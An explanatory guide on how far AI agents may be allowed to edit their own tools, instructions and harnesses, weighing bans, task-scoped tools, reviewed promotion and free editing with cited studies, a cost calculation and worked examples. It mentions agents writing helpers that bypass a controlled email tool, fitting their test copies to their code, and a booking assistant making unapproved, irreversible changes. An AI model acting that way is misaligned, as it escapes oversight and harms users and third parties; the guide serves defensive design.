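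The delay before a rollback matters because a faulty tool can trigger payments that the rollback doesn't reverse. Suppose the company pays suppliers 30 days after the date of an order, and the day-first edit has reached the live import script. An American supplier's order from 3 April arrives with the date `04/03/2026`. The script reads it as 4 March, so the payment program treats the bill as due and pays it that night instead of on 3 May. The next morning, the team notices and restores version 1.0.0. New orders get the right dates, but the wrong date is still in the database and the supplier already has the money.

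Shi and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such effects. One is compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. The team could correct the stored date and ask the supplier to return the money or treat it as an early payment. Compensation rarely restores everything, because the supplier may refuse, the bank may charge a fee, and someone has to explain the mistake. The team also needs to know which orders the faulty version handled. It can find them if the import script stores its version or hash with every row it writes. Otherwise, someone has to compare weeks of orders with the suppliers' original files.

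The other way is to delay the effect until somebody has checked the work. The import script could write new orders to a holding table, and the payment program could ignore them until the next morning's checks. With 30 days to pay, a one-night delay does almost no harm. The same delay would be a nuisance for an agent that answers customers' questions, so an operator might hold back only refunds and contract changes and send ordinary replies immediately.

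Rolling back a tool can also cause faults. Suppose version 1.1.0 stores dates as `2026-04-03` and the monthly report now expects that format. If the team goes back to 1.0.0, which stores them as `04/03/2026`, the report may fail or confuse the day with the month. The owner should test the rollback on a copy of the database before releasing 1.1.0, while nothing yet depends on the new format.

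## Choosing a rule for a particular deployment

An agent's freedom to modify its tools should depend on what those tools can reach, because restoring an old version does not undo the emails and payments that a faulty version sent. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the possible damage from an agent's failure grows with the trust and permissions its user has granted. The same agent may therefore need different rules in different deployments.

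An operator can forbid all tool changes, allow only new tools that are deleted when the task ends, allow edits to private copies that someone reviews before release, or let the agent edit freely. Each rule has serious arguments for it, and an operator can apply different rules to different files.

### No tool changes

People test and approve an agent with a particular set of tools, and keeping that set fixed means the agent that runs is the one they tested. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that installs plugins or rewrites its own instructions may have quite different abilities by its next call, so the approval no longer describes it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a small helper to send emails directly, bypassing the controlled email tool and any limit it places on who may receive messages.

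Much security guidance leans this way. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, part of the security company's catalogue of AI risks, recommends blocking self-modification at run time and write-protecting the agent's code and configuration. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends an approved list of tools and versions, and cryptographic proof that agents are running "expected and unmodified code". It also advises organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices mature.

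Neither document discusses scratch scripts, so counting a throwaway parser as forbidden self-modification is a strict reading. A complete ban also requires removing the shell, since an agent with a shell can always write a program. In Mak and colleagues' office tasks, replacing the shell with a fixed catalogue of tools lowered performance a lot in software work and hardly at all in corporate law.

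### New tools that last for one task

Operators can let an agent write tools during a task and delete them afterwards while keeping most of the measured benefit. Live-SWE-agent achieved its higher scores with tools that it discarded after each problem. Deleting the tools also prevents people from coming to depend on them and later agents from misapplying them.

Deleting tools also prevents clutter. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents as their collection of tools, skills and specialist helper agents grows. Some agents began failing tasks they had solved earlier, although the model had not changed. In the worst case, when helper agents were added, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% on the benchmark's measure. The researchers supplied these additions, so the result doesn't show that agent-made tools would do the same harm. But an agent that saves every script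 also has a growing collection to choose from.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends controls that come close to this rule. The controls block writes outside the workspace and writes to configuration files anywhere, but the agent can still create scripts in the workspace. It can also edit supplied scripts there, so the operator has to protect supplied tools separately.

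The drawback is that shared tools stay broken. An agent under this rule could diagnose the Leeds fault but not prepare a repair to the import script.

### Private copies and reviewed promotion

An agent that has found a fault in a shared tool is often well placed to write the repair. Someone else should approve it because a change can fix one problem and cause another. Tayebati and colleagues measured how often this happened when agents wrote their own operating instructions. After a failure, the agent could propose a new instruction. Where possible, a program outside the agent then reran up to three sessions with that failure and up to two sessions in which something had gone well. It kept the instruction only if the relevant score rose by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one of the failed sessions and no score fell by that much in any session.

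These reruns led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them (55%), the new instruction fixed the original failure but damaged something that had worked before. An agent that kept every change solving its immediate problem would have kept all 211. Switching the import script to day-first dates is the same kind of change. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the 211, but the checks probably also missed some damage, because each covered so few sessions.

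The full review process raised spending by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long. It also judged each instruction separately, which didn't prevent the instructions from harming performance as a set. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the agent began 0.017 points ahead of an unmodified agent and finished 0.016 behind, while its active instructions grew from 13 to 70. A team that promotes many changes therefore needs to retest the whole set periodically.

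The experiment is good evidence that agents often propose changes with harmful side effects, though it tested written instructions, not tools. It does not show how much the review improved results, because it did not include an agent that kept all its proposals.

### Free editing

Xia and colleagues, who built Live-SWE-agent, argue that agents are software and can be modified like any other software. They experimented only with tools, but they believe an agent could improve its entire loop as it works, including its main instructions and workflow. They also want agents to save useful tools for later tasks. They reason that there are too many possible harness designs for people to find the best one by hand. 王 came to a similar view of DeepSeek Harness, whose swappable parts seemed excessive for human users but made more sense if agents would be rebuilding it.

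The best evidence for free editing comes from *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026). Exo is a harness that lets an agent rewrite its tools, prompts and the code that selects what the model sees, and then continue the same task. In one experiment, agents played a version of the online game RuneScape and had to raise their combat skills to the maximum. Exo spent $0.31 in the first ten minutes, compared with $0.12 for Codex, because it was building a tool that combined many combat actions into one call. By the time each finished, Exo had spent $3.71 and Codex $7.26.

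On AppWorld, Exo passed 96.9% of tasks both with and without permission to edit its harness, but its cost per new task was 61% lower with permission. The restricted agent still had a shell, so this comparison measures the value of editing the harness more directly than the Live-SWE-agent results do.

The savings depended on repetition. When the goal was to complete as many different quests as possible, Exo cost $0.28 per quest point and Codex $0.24, because a tool built for one quest was rarely useful in the next. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, made few edits and did not reuse its tools on new tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) also found that gains from changing a harness are unreliable and costly, and often don't carry over to other tasks.

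Even Exo puts some things out of the agent's reach, because a faulty edit could disable both the agent and the code it would need to repair itself. Krentsel and colleagues protect the stored credentials and keep a history that the agent can add to but not alter. A separate program, the guardian, controls whether a new version takes effect. By default, it checks only that the new version builds, not that it works correctly. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which the agent can write and run its own code but cannot change its network rules or its configuration folder.

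Supporters of free editing and of reviewed promotion thus agree that something outside the agent should control which changes take effect. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), likewise names independent validation as one of the main constraints on self-improving systems. The two groups differ on how much checking a change needs before it takes effect. Krentsel and colleagues leave open how to match the checking to the possible consequences.

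### Five decisions, in order

An operator can work out the amount of checking file by file. Write access comes last because it depends on the earlier answers.

1. **Classify the files.** Sort everything the agent could write to into agent-made tools, supplied tools, checkers and permission settings. If a file fits two groups, use the stricter one. Treat files that start programs automatically, such as Git hooks, as permission settings.
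2. **Identify who shares them.** List the people, scheduled jobs and other agents that will run each file or rely on its results. If nobody knows, assume that others use it.
3. **Ask whether damage can be undone.** Consider what the tool does when it runs, who would notice a fault, and how soon.
4. **Decide who checks the result.** Choose a person or program that the agent cannot influence, and give them the evidence they need, such as the supplier's delivery notes.
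5. **Set write access, lifetime and logging.** Enforce the access limits with the operating system, delete anything without a reason to stay, and keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

The third decision needs the most care, because restoring a file may be easier than reversing the other effects of a change. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. That customer had never agreed to the use of an agent. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a less visible problem, in which memories that an agent forms while following a bad instruction remain after the old instruction is restored.

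For the fourth decision, the Australian Signals Directorate says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should determine when an action needs human approval. If the agent decided, it would skip the approval meant to catch a risk whenever it underestimated that risk. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that access controls must work even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

Logging can also trigger a new approval. *Authorization Architectures* suggests tying an agent's credentials to a hash of its instructions, model and tool list, so that any change cancels the credentials until someone renews them. This suits a stable set of supplied tools, but an agent that writes scratch scripts would constantly lose its credentials unless the operator left those scripts out of the hash.

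### A break-even calculation

If a team can notice and repair the damage from a bad edit, it can compare the average benefit of permission with the average cost. Let *g* be the increase in the share of tasks solved, *v* the value of one extra solved task, *c* the added running cost per task, and *H* the cost of one harmful edit. Permission pays on average if the number of extra harmful edits per task is below

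(*g* × *v* − *c*) / *H*

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent's solve rate was 4.8 percentage points higher, and it cost $0.12 more per issue. If each extra solved issue is worth $50, the gain is 0.048 × $50 = $2.40 per task, or $2.28 after the added cost. If a harmful edit costs $5,000, letting the agent modify its tools is worthwhile only if doing so adds fewer than about one harmful edit per 2,193 tasks ($5,000 ÷ $2.28).

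The $50 and $5,000 figures are assumptions, and changing them substantially changes the answer. The table shows how many tasks there must be, on average, for each extra harmful edit.

| Value of an extra solved issue | Harmful edit costs $500 | Harmful edit costs $5,000 | Harmful edit costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,389 | 13,889 | 138,889 |
| $50 | 219 | 2,193 | 21,930 |
| $200 | 53 | 527 | 5,274 |

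If an extra solved issue is worth less than $2.50, allowing agents to modify their tools loses money even if none of the edits are harmful. The 4.8-point gain reflects the effect of encouraging agents to make tools, rather than just permitting it, so a team deciding whether to allow other kinds of edits should measure its own gain.

Letting an agent modify its tools can justify much less risk when it saves money but does not help the agent solve more tasks. Exo cost $0.218 less per new AppWorld task than the agent that could not edit its harness. If a harmful edit costs $5,000, that saving pays for at most one harmful edit in about 22,900 tasks.

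Few teams could confirm that harmful edits are this rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,193, a team would need to run about 6,570 tasks without a harmful edit. At 20 tasks a day, that would take almost 11 months, and the model will probably change in that time.

### Harm that an average hides

An average is misleading when a loss is so large and permanent that later gains can't make up for it. Suppose one edit in two million causes $2 million of damage. The average cost is $1 per task, well below the $2.28 gain. A company that runs 4,000 tasks a year gains about $9,120 a year but has a 0.2% chance each year of losing $2 million. If that loss would close the company, there would be no later gains to offset it. The average also combines the company's benefit with harm to other people, such as the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

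Undetected harm distorts the calculation differently, because it never enters the records. Suppose a team finds one harmful edit in 5,000 tasks and concludes that allowing edits is worthwhile. If it notices only one harmful edit in five, the true rate is one in 1,000. Harmful edits then cost an average of $5 per task, which is more than the gain. Each harmful edit also costs more the longer it goes unnoticed. For example, if an edit gives a shared import script the wrong date order, the script adds more bad records every night.

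The calculation is therefore useful for scratch tools and for private copies that someone will test. The team should not use it to decide whether an agent may edit a test, a log or its permission settings, since those edits can hide the harm the team is trying to count. The team also should not use the calculation for edits to a live tool that sends payments.

### A bug fix in a disposable container

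Suppose an agent repairs the Leeds import in a container that the harness deletes afterwards. The container has a copy of the repository and some sample files, but no password for the live database and no general network access. The agent's own scripts affect nobody else. The import script is a shared tool, but the agent has only a copy, so any damage disappears with the container. The script's owner and the official tests check the repair before anyone uses it.

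| File | Write access | Lifetime | Check and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch scripts | Free, in a temporary folder | Until the container's deletion | The harness logs each command and keeps a copy of each script |
| Copy of the import script | Free | Only the proposed repair leaves the container | The official tests, then the script's owner |
| Copy of the tests | Free | Edits leave only as proposals | A person compares them with the delivery notes |
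| Permission settings and Git hooks | None | No changes | The harness logs every refused attempt |

This combines task-scoped tools with reviewed promotion. Requiring approval for changes inside the container would add little, because every change is checked before it reaches the live system.

The rule is too loose if anything other than the proposed changes remains after the task, such as a scratch script in the repair or a background process that is still running. The team should reject that repair, fix the filter or the cleanup, and rerun the task in a new container. If the agent's copies of the tests often pass while the official ones fail, the agent may be fitting the tests to its code. The team should then read the edits and temporarily make the agent's copies read-only.

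The rule is too strict if the agent keeps stopping to ask permission to run scripts that people always approve, or if repairs fail because it can't install a library that the tests need. The team can fix these problems by allowing all scripts in the temporary folder and adding the library to the container's starting image. Neither problem justifies unlocking the permission settings. A more dangerous sign that the rule is too strict is that developers start running the agent outside the container to avoid delays.

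### A customer-service agent with shared tools

A shop's customer-service agent needs much tighter limits. It might run all day, answering messages, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails with tools that human staff and other agents also use. A bad edit to one of those tools could affect hundreds of customers before anyone noticed.

A long-running agent's work has no obvious point at which a task ends, so the operator has to choose one. If the operator treats each conversation as a task, the harness deletes scratch files when the conversation closes, which also stops one customer's details from reaching the next customer.

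| File | Write access | Lifetime | Check and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch scripts | None at first; later, perhaps, in a sandbox without network access | One conversation | The harness keeps a copy of each script |
| Refund, order and email tools | None on the live versions; free on copies with invented customers | Until the owner releases a new version | The owner tests each release, and the log records its hash with every action |
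| Saved instructions | Proposals only | Until a set review date | Reruns of old conversations, then a member of staff |
| Conversation logs and quality scores | None | As long as company policy requires | A separate service writes them |
| Permission settings | None | Until the operator changes them | The log records every change |

The live tools follow the no-changes rule, while their copies follow reviewed promotion. Scratch scripts can wait until staff find requests that the agent cannot handle without them. This follows the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to start with limited access, then expand or withdraw it according to how the agent performs.

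The case for letting this agent rewrite its own instructions is modest. Tayebati and colleagues' reviewed instructions raised scores by 0.012 to 0.032 on simulated retail and airline conversations, but only one of the eight results was clearly distinguishable from chance. Their checks also slowed the agent considerably, so a shop should run them overnight instead of while a customer waits.

Pinned tools still need an authorisation check at every use. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent with a scheduling component from another company. The organisation gives the component broad access at startup, and the agent still relies on that decision after an attacker takes over the component. The attacker then reaches account functions and, through neighbouring agents, billing and refunds. Checking each request separately, and keeping the refund system's password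 away from the agent, would limit the damage.

One sign that the rule is too loose is an email that appears in the mail server's records but not in the email tool's log, which suggests that the agent has found or written another way to send messages. Other signs are a tool whose hash doesn't match its release, an unexplained rise in refunds, or worse results on old test conversations as saved instructions accumulate. The operator should first withdraw the agent's access to live systems, then restore the last approved tools and instructions and remove any memories the agent formed under the newer ones. Staff can then use the logged hashes to find the affected customers and remedy any harm. *Layered Mutability* treats slow oversight as a risk in itself, because a bad change has more time to spread before anyone reverts it.

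If the rule is too strict, staff may make the same correction by hand every day, or useful proposals may wait weeks for a reviewer. The agent may also pass simple requests to staff because a tool lacks an option. Adding that option or assigning another reviewer usually solves the problem. For example, if the refund tool can't split a refund between two cards, its owner can release a version that does, so the agent doesn't need to edit it.

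### Do bans lead to opaque commands?

A common-sense objection to banning agent-made tools is that agents will do the same work in long, one-off commands that people find harder to read. Suppose an agent wants to list the dates in the Leeds file that are valid in either order. Without permission to save a script, it might run this:

```
python -c "import csv; [print(r['date']) for r in csv.DictReader(open('leeds.csv')) if int(r['date'][:2]) <= 12 and int(r['date'][3:5]) <= 12]"
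```

With permission, it could save the same code in a properly laid-out file and run this:

```
python list_ambiguous_dates.py leeds.csv
```

Xia and colleagues found that agents without custom tools often took several steps to do a basic search. In Mak and colleagues' study, agents wrote longer shell commands when they could not save tools.

The objection holds for a ban on saving scripts if the agent still has a shell. Such a ban only removes the file that a reviewer could read, a scanner could check and the harness could hash. An operator who keeps the shell is better off allowing scratch scripts.

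However, the shorter command is easier to audit only if the harness saves a copy of the script with each run. Otherwise, the log contains only the script's name, whereas the long command above puts all its code there.

The objection also doesn't support letting agents edit shared tools, tests or permission settings. A one-line command can overwrite those files as easily as a saved script can, but an operating-system lock stops both.
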